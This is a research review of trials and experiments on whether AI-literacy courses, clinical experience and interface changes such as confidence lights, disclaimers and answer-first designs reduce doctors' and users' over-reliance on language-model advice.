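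Among the 58 doctors who finished the trial, the group with ChatGPT scored an average of 71.4% and the group without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier American trial that found almost no benefit. In late 2023, 25 doctors had access to GPT-4, a model now long out of date, and another 25 had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors had received no comparable course, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a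 month or had never used one. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in writing prompts might help.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work as suggesting that language models may help doctors more when they come with AI-literacy training, and LUMS calls training in critical evaluation essential. Both may be right, but comparing the Lahore result with that of the other trial is poor evidence for either claim.

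| | Goh and colleagues | Lahore trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| Course on language models | No | Yes, both groups |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

(The American scores are medians and the Lahore scores are averages.)

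Doctors who had a language model scored about the same in both trials, though the trained doctors scored slightly lower. The trials differ mainly in how doctors did without one. The American doctors scored 74% and the Pakistani doctors 43%, so the Americans had much less to gain from a chatbot. The cases may also have been harder or the graders stricter in one trial, so these scores do not show that one country's doctors are better.

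The more basic problem is that the Lahore researchers randomised access to ChatGPT and not the course. Both groups took the course, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The 27.5 points are the benefit of ChatGPT to trained doctors. Working out what the course added to that benefit would also require knowing how much ChatGPT would have helped untrained doctors in Pakistan with the same cases. If it would have raised their scores by 10 points, the course added 17.5 points to the benefit, but if it would have raised them by 27, the course added almost nothing.

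Other trials show how much the benefit of access to a language model varies. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial of 68 students in which 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct with a language model, compared with only 32.4% without one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points. The review suggests that the task, the scoring or the information available could explain why this result differs from the one on diagnosis.

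Goh and colleagues' data are weak evidence that familiarity with language models helps. Among doctors who used them more than once a month, GPT-4 was associated with a gain of 5 points (−7 to 16), compared with a loss of half a point (−8 to 7) among the others. The subgroups were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Lahore trial of access to ChatGPT also shows little about catching errors, because the researchers planted none. ChatGPT alone did better than the doctors who used it, so on average they would have done better by deferring to it more.

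But deferring completely to the AI would have been a mistake. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. According to Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the study, these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. This fits what other researchers have found about contextual errors. However, scores vary from one attempt to the next, so doctors would have outscored the AI in some cases by luck. Qazi's explanation also seems to come from looking at the cases afterwards.

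### Trained doctors given wrong advice

The other Lahore trial used planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate outputs critically. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors could consult or ignore.

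Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received then graded the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
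| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The journal *NEJM AI* published the trial with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 18.9 points for the reasoning score. The preprint's interval was slightly wider, at 8.3 to 19.7 points. In both versions, the errors clearly harmed the doctors' reasoning.

These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered performance, because they include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where a wrong recommendation lowered performance by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points. Both figures are rough estimates, not results from the trial, and would be too high if doctors who noticed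 an error became wary and then rejected good advice on other cases.

The comparison group may also have received some wrong advice. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), specifies only that this group's recommendations would contain no deliberately introduced errors. Any mistakes ChatGPT made by itself would have reached both groups and reduced the difference between them.

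This trial cannot show whether AI training works, because all 44 doctors were trained. They lost 14 points on the overall score. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect on the loss, and if they would have lost only 8, it made the loss worse, perhaps by giving doctors too much confidence in their ability to use ChatGPT. The published result would be the same in all three cases. Sánchez makes the same criticism and, for that reason, rates the trial as a preliminary signal.

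The trial shows that doctors are still vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, even when they can ignore the advice and use other resources. A hospital that lets staff use a chatbot because they have completed a course should not assume they will catch its errors. The problem could be worse in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer and people miss a larger share of them.

The trial also had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the doctors who received some wrong advice would have done better with no advice. They scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% that doctors without ChatGPT scored in the trial of access, but these were different experiments, and the cases may not have been equally hard.

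### What an untrained group would add

To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign doctors to it at random. They could recruit doctors who want to take the course, train a random half immediately, and train the rest after the test. In the test, every doctor would diagnose some cases with correct advice and some with incorrect advice. Each case would come with correct advice for some doctors and incorrect advice for others, so that researchers would not mistake a difference in difficulty between cases for an effect of the advice.

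The results would fill four cells, one for each combination of trained or untrained doctors and right or wrong advice. The invented scores in this table illustrate why all four matter. The last column is the average score if one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice | Average when 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 85 | 57 | 28 | 83.6 |
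| Course that only adds suspicion | 75 | 67 | 8 | 74.6 |
| Course that improves discernment | 85 | 71 | 14 | 84.3 |

After the course that teaches suspicion of AI advice, wrong advice lowers doctors' scores by 8 points instead of 28, so the course looks best if researchers report only that measure. But in a clinic where 19 of every 20 recommendations are right, doctors who took it would do worse than doctors who took no course.

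A trial covering all four combinations of trained or untrained doctors and right or wrong advice would need more doctors than either Lahore trial had. With 22 doctors in each group, the published estimate of the harm from errors is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. Comparing that harm between trained and untrained doctors combines two such estimates, so with 88 doctors the uncertainty would be about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a course halves a 14-point loss, researchers would need roughly 176 doctors, four times as many as in the planted-error trial. They would need fewer if each doctor saw both right and wrong advice, because they could then compare the same doctor's scores with each.

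A group that worked without AI would be a useful addition. If trained doctors did better even without a chatbot, the course had probably taught them something about diagnosis or about answering this kind of test. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the effect lasted.

As of October 2026, no trial of this kind with clinicians appears to have been published. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August and found only one randomised trial that bears on whether training protects doctors, the planted-error trial from Lahore. His review is not exhaustive, since it describes Goh and colleagues' trial as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis and omits the Lahore trial of access. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another trial with doctors, also recruited only those with AI training, because it tested nudges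 rather than the training.

### A lecture followed by practice

Medical schools cannot easily give every student 20 hours of AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of much shorter training for second-year students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

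Of 185 students, 65 gave a more accurate ranking after using the chatbot, 26 gave a less accurate one, and 94 showed no change in accuracy. The chatbot seems to have helped more often than it harmed. But the pilot had no control group, so it cannot show whether the lecture affected this ratio or how many students would have improved just by thinking about the case again.

Students whose first rankings were least accurate improved the most. This is plausible because they had the most to learn from the chatbot, but part of their improvement is probably a statistical artefact. A student with a perfect ranking cannot improve, and students who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to do better on a second.

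Hayden and colleagues also found that students whose accuracy changed, whether it improved or worsened, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students rated how much the AI influenced them, not whether the influence was good. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot would truthfully report being influenced. Students were also unlikely to make a change they thought was for the worse. The 26 students who went wrong are better evidence of the problem than the ratings.

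Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such a lecture and case with a teacher-led discussion. The teacher could show the 26 students where they had abandoned a better ranking, so the exercise would give them practice with feedback on their errors. A controlled trial could test whether this would help them with the next case.

### Checking the sources

Courses often advise people to check a chatbot's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do with such sources in an experiment on skin disease. They built a system that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that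 answer, and gave a final answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They used the system's answers selectively, adopting them 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and keeping their own 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong.

The results differed greatly depending on whether the doctors thought a source supported the answer. The table covers only decisions in which a doctor and the system had disagreed and one of them was right. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

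| Doctor's view of the sources | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source supported the answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 28 of 121 (23.1%) | 0.34 | 0.56 |

A source that seemed to support an answer made doctors far more willing to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. In 15 of 23 cases, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that they believed the evidence supported. Sensitivity also looks lower in those cases, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

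Checking the sources was still useful. When most of the doctors who rated a question agreed that a source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. The problem is the few wrong answers that pass this check. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the sources, so it is unclear whether the sources themselves misled the doctors. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

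A course that only teaches doctors to check that the source supports the claim would therefore leave them exposed to these errors. They also need to ask whether the source answers the question about this patient, and what evidence supports their own answer before they abandon it, which takes medical knowledge to do well.

### Does clinical experience protect doctors?

Experienced doctors should be harder to mislead because they are more likely to know the right answer. A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions from a simulated AI. As Sánchez describes it, the 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions.

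A more recent experiment used written reports instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 invented breast cases to 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or clearly contradicted it. Ten of the residents were advanced and had completed a period of work in breast radiology. The table shows how often each group rated the mammogram correctly or, in the experiment with residents, recommended the right next step.

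| Experiment | Readers | With right AI advice | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

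Experience helped in both experiments, but by very different amounts. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. In the other experiment, the advanced residents were hardly affected.

The tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read cases that ChatGPT had written to fit a diagnosis, with the findings already described in words. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A reader who knows that the described lump is suspicious will notice that a low risk estimate makes no sense. A mammogram is more ambiguous, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The results from ten advanced residents are therefore weak evidence that a fourth-year trainee is safe from bad advice.

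When the AI's advice was correct, the three groups in Dratsch and colleagues' study performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only when its AI was correct would have found little reason to prefer the experienced readers.

Experts who stay accurate despite wrong advice may be better judges of AI, or they may just trust their own reading and pay less attention to the machine, in which case they also miss out on its good advice. The residents' ratings suggest that they were judging the advice. On a scale of 1 to 5, advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones. Early residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had some sense that the wrong estimates were less reliable, but many still followed them.

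The pattern extends beyond breast imaging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted AI less, which may partly explain their smaller drop. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians' accuracy was 62.5% when an AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. The effect of wrong suggestions depended on whether the clinicians had finished their clinical training.

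These studies compared people who already differed in clinical experience, and none tested AI training. Such people may also differ in age, confidence or the kinds of cases they see. In the Lahore trials, every doctor took the AI course, and the published comparisons do not separate doctors by experience. We therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether a 20-hour course would protect a junior doctor as well as a few more years in the specialty would, though the gap between early and advanced residents is large enough to make that seem unlikely.

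Experience also helps little when it does not include the relevant knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The medicine was invented, so the doctors could not know from medical school how it worked and had to rely on how each patient responded. They saw enough responses to discover that both kinds of patient were equally sensitive, but physicians, too, "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions," according to the paper's subtitle.

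In another experiment Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. If doctors are about as easily misled by a colleague, part of the problem lies in how they take advice from anyone. Courses on AI that teach how language models work would not address that part, but practice in forming and defending their own diagnosis might.

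Experienced readers can also become less watchful when an AI system flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained an unusually high number of errors, but the readers had found many of these cancers without AI, so they had the skill to detect them.

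If clinical skill is the better protection, hospitals have reason to worry about losing it. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres that introduced AI to help them spot growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. A longer study that assigned some endoscopists to regular sessions without AI could test whether practice prevents the decline.

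## Experiments that change the checking task instead of the person

If a hospital can't rely on a course or clinical experience to protect its doctors, it can change what they see when they use the AI. This is arguably a better use of money and effort. A 20-hour course for 500 doctors takes 10,000 working hours, and part of it goes out of date with the next model. A change to the screen reaches all 500 doctors on the day the hospital installs it, and they see it as they make each decision, when they may have forgotten the course.

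The interface can also make checking easier. When an error takes an hour to fix, a five-minute check saves time only if more than one output in 12 is wrong. If a link to the right page of the source cuts the check to 30 seconds, that threshold falls to one in 120. Few people will read an explanation that is as hard to follow as the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

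*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Designers can try either by changing the interface, without training users.

### A traffic light for doctors

In the earlier Lahore trial, doctors trained in using AI scored 14 points lower when the AI's recommendations contained planted errors. The same researchers have since tested a change to the checking task. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial with 72 doctors, all of whom had also been trained in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations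 for three of the cases.

The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating with a coloured light for each recommendation. The platform calculated each rating by averaging confidence scores from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

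Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the model was different and the interval includes a trivial benefit. The score also combines all six cases, so it does not show whether the light led doctors to reject some of the correct recommendations.

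The trial tested the two cues together, but the light is the more likely cause of the gain. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. It was probably also misleading here, because half of the recommendations were wrong.

The light gave doctors information about each case that the control group did not have. If a light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, someone who obeyed it without reading the cases would have a d′ of 2.1, slightly better than the person trained in discernment in the invented example at the start of this report. The gain in the trial is therefore not evidence that doctors became better judges of AI. Testing whether they did would require further cases without the light. Adding a group whose lights had random colours would also show how much of the gain came just from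 a prompt to look again.

Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whether it came from the doctor or the light, but the source matters when the light is missing or wrong.

### When the raters share the error

Planted errors may make the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 may have recognised them easily. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90% and ChatGPT recommends a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.1 is 98% confident in it, and the other two models are 85% and 88% confident. The average is 90.3%, so the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 86.5% and the light would be red. A hospital could fix this by not letting a model rate its own answers.

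Mistakes that all the raters make are harder to deal with. If each of three models misses 20% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they miss the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated guideline, that rises to 20%.

The raters are especially likely to all miss a contextual error. If the prompt doesn't mention the patient's fungal infection, no model has the information needed to flag immediate HIV treatment as a mistake. A doctor with a vague doubt about the advice may then dismiss that doubt because three models approved the advice.

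Some evidence suggests that displayed confidence changes how much people rely on an AI without making them more accurate. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people relied on the AI more when it displayed high confidence, and they reported less mental effort, but the type of AI assistance made no significant difference to their accuracy. Before buying a warning light, a hospital should ask how doctors perform when all the raters approve a wrong recommendation, and whether they would do better without the light.

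### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three simpler changes. The experiment used GPT-4o, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it measured both kinds of reliance error. Four hundred crowd workers answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, both before and after seeing advice that was randomly good or bad.

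One group received plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. In the third group, red or pink highlighting marked words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out the answer it led to.

The table covers only questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their estimate towards it at all, and advice counts as bad if it would not have improved the estimate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice. Bo and colleagues do not report d′, but it can be calculated from the rates they give.

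| Version | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: good advice rejected | Logic: d′ | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | 85% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | 78% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Highlighting | 38%* | 48% | 0.36 | 77% | 7% | 0.74 |
| Hidden answer | 37%* | 42% | 0.53 | 57%* | 33%* | 0.26 |

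Hiding the answer had the clearest effect. In the jar task, it reduced over-reliance by 28 points and increased under-reliance by 24, so people seem to have relied on the AI less without getting better at telling when it was right. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the last step of the calculation was worth the effort.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). This is hard to reconcile with Skitka's experiment, in which the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no significant effect. It would be a mistake to base a policy on this result, because Bo and colleagues made 36 overlapping comparisons between the interventions and plain advice, and one or two would probably have reached significance by chance. The improvement was also not significant for the jars, and nobody saw the disclaimer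 more than four times.

None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

The form of an explanation may matter more than a warning attached to it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, though more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

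### Extra work and bonuses

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested changes to the workflow on a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 American crowd workers to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the values themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. The final version appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

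The experiment randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. Before the seven scored values, everyone checked three others, which were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could win a 75p bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%, on top of their £1.95 pay.

People who had to type a correction flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues therefore suggest that one group of workers should judge the values and another should correct them. But people who had to type corrections also flagged fewer right values by mistake. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only flagged errors, and this small advantage disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything.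 Splitting the job still makes sense where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in a medical record.

Starting the emissions experiment with three wrong values had no clear effect, although a single early failure in AutoCAMS made students check more. Feedback may explain the difference. AutoCAMS operators find out when a diagnosis was wrong, but participants in the emissions experiment seem not to have been told about errors, so anyone who missed the first three would have learned nothing from them.

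The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It was small, and people who doubted they could reach the top 10% had little reason to try harder. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each corrected error, and this result does not rule out that such a bonus could work. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced over-reliance, so the size and form of a reward may matter.

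Participants' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of missed errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more wrong values, and sceptics were more accurate overall.

The sceptics' greater accuracy does not show that a course should make people sceptical. The researchers measured attitudes and did not change them, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. The high error rate also favoured them. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a person would have been right 57% of the time by flagging everything and 43% of the time by accepting everything. Sceptics also flagged more of the correct values, so they might do worse than other people in an office where one value in 20 is wrong.

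Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which values count. Those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but this did not give participants the understanding they needed to use them. In one table, the AI's value was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Doing so required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

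### Making people answer first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this approach to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. A common version for AI is to make users give their own answer before they see the AI's.

*AI Watchdog* reports that such interruptions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of these designs did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need interruptions most.

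People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may still abandon a right answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people make decisions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of those (46%) the person changed to a wrong answer. Everyone answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without doing so.

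Participants then answered again with one of six aids. Accuracy improved significantly when they saw the AI's confidence, but not when they had to state their own confidence or when the AI asked them questions to make them reflect. Another aid gave feedback as a chart of the person's and the AI's performance over time. Its effect on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists it as a success. With only 18 people using each aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

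Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly with 70 clinicians. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's, then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, so answering first had no apparent advantage. With conventional resources, clinicians scored 75%.

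The AI may have undermined the exercise by copying the doctors. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later analysis of 58 cases. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but all three of the clinician's diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. As with ordinary chatbots, the remedy is to keep the person's own answer out of the prompt.

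People may also refuse to use a tool that keeps interrupting them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reviews earlier work in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often those that users found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that sells a chatbot therefore has a commercial reason to leave such designs out.

### Why training may still be needed

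An interface protects people only while they are using it. A doctor's hospital system may have a warning light that the chatbot on her phone lacks. If she has learned only to obey the light, she will be poorly prepared without it. Reading the patient's file before the AI's answer works with either tool.

Prompts may also lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The same could happen with a warning light if most of its warnings are false. If a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, about nine in ten red lights are justified in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong. In a clinic where one recommendation in 100 is wrong, more than nine in ten are false alarms. The Lahore trial was planned as a single session of about 75 minutes, so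 it could not test whether doctors would still respond to the light after months of use.

A red light does not supply the correct diagnosis, so someone still has to act on the signal. Users may also need to learn what a signal means. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment marked words to which the model had given a low probability. A correct word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit just as well, and a false statement can have a high probability. Bo and colleagues suggest that people might interpret such signals better with more training.

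These are good arguments for teaching people their subject and the limits of the particular tool they use, but much weaker arguments for a general course on how language models work.

### Testing training and the interface together

The Lahore trial cannot show whether the light would help untrained doctors, because everyone in it had taken a course. Training might make the light more useful by teaching doctors which errors the light misses, or it might make the light less necessary. To find out, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the light. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

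A few studies come close. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested five interfaces on 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 crowd workers. But the tutors had been trained to tutor, and they differed from the crowd workers in other ways, such as being 17 years younger on average. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks and measured users' data literacy without teaching it. The interface's effect on accuracy varied somewhat between literacy groups, but the planned comparison of high and low literacy was not significant.

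An experiment with doctors would need four groups: both the course and the light, the course only, the light only, and neither. The most informative cases would be wrong recommendations that all the raters approve. If training gives doctors judgement of their own, doctors with both should reject more of these recommendations than doctors with the light alone, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

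## Surveys and records of ordinary use

People in an experiment know they are being tested and have little to do except judge the outputs. Surveys and usage records cover people with other work to do, such as an office worker with 40 emails to answer, in much larger numbers than most trials. But these people chose for themselves whether to learn about AI or check an answer, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

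### Do people who know more about AI judge it better?

The evidence is mixed on whether people with high AI literacy are good at judging AI outputs, as they should be if AI literacy helps.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and then estimate their own scores. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 participants found the same pattern.

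People who overestimate a score they earned with AI probably also overestimate how many of the answers they accepted were right. But someone can be bad at estimating a total and still be reasonably good at deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

People often call this kind of overconfidence the "Dunning-Kruger effect", the tendency of the least able people to overestimate themselves the most. In the Aalto studies, that pattern disappeared when people used AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which cites the Aalto work, also treats the effect as a limited metaphor for how AI affects people's knowledge of their own ability.

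Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, studied how programmers respond to bad advice from an AI system. The protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, describes a contextual error in which the AI cannot see the programmer's data file, so it guesses the column names and may suggest code that uses columns that do not exist. Programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice, especially when it was bad, "but not exclusively." They seem to have been somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also more suspicious of advice in general, which led them to reject some good advice.

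*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, an automated summary on the website of the vendor OwnYourAI, reports that among 542 American programmers, advice-taking fell by 5.6% when the advice was bad and by 3.5% for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. If these figures are right, both effects were small, and most programmers treated unworkable suggestions much like workable ones.

The researchers theorize that people tend to blame a bad answer on the AI's abilities and overlook circumstances such as a missing file. They expected programmers with higher AI literacy to make this mistake less often, and so to return more readily to accepting good advice on the next task. That understanding would be useful, since a programmer who knows the AI failed because a file was missing can predict when it will fail again.

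Unlike most studies in this field, this one had its design reviewed before data collection, so the researchers could not quietly change their predictions to fit the results. It appears in *Registered Reports*, a list of such studies kept by the information systems journal BISE.

Two older experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Those less familiar with machine learning were more likely to follow machine-learning recommendations.

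The Aalto team measured how well people judged their own scores, while the other researchers studied how readily people took advice, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

### Measured literacy and taught literacy

These studies measured people's existing AI literacy and looked for differences between those with more and those with less. None of them taught people AI literacy and observed what happened.

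One problem is that people choose whether to learn about AI. Programmers who read about language models in their spare time may also be better programmers, and may catch a reference to a nonexistent column by looking at the data file. The apparent benefit of AI literacy would come from skill at the task, and a course on AI would not reproduce it. Self-selection could also explain the Aalto result. AI enthusiasts are more likely to study AI, and may also be optimistic about any work they do with it.

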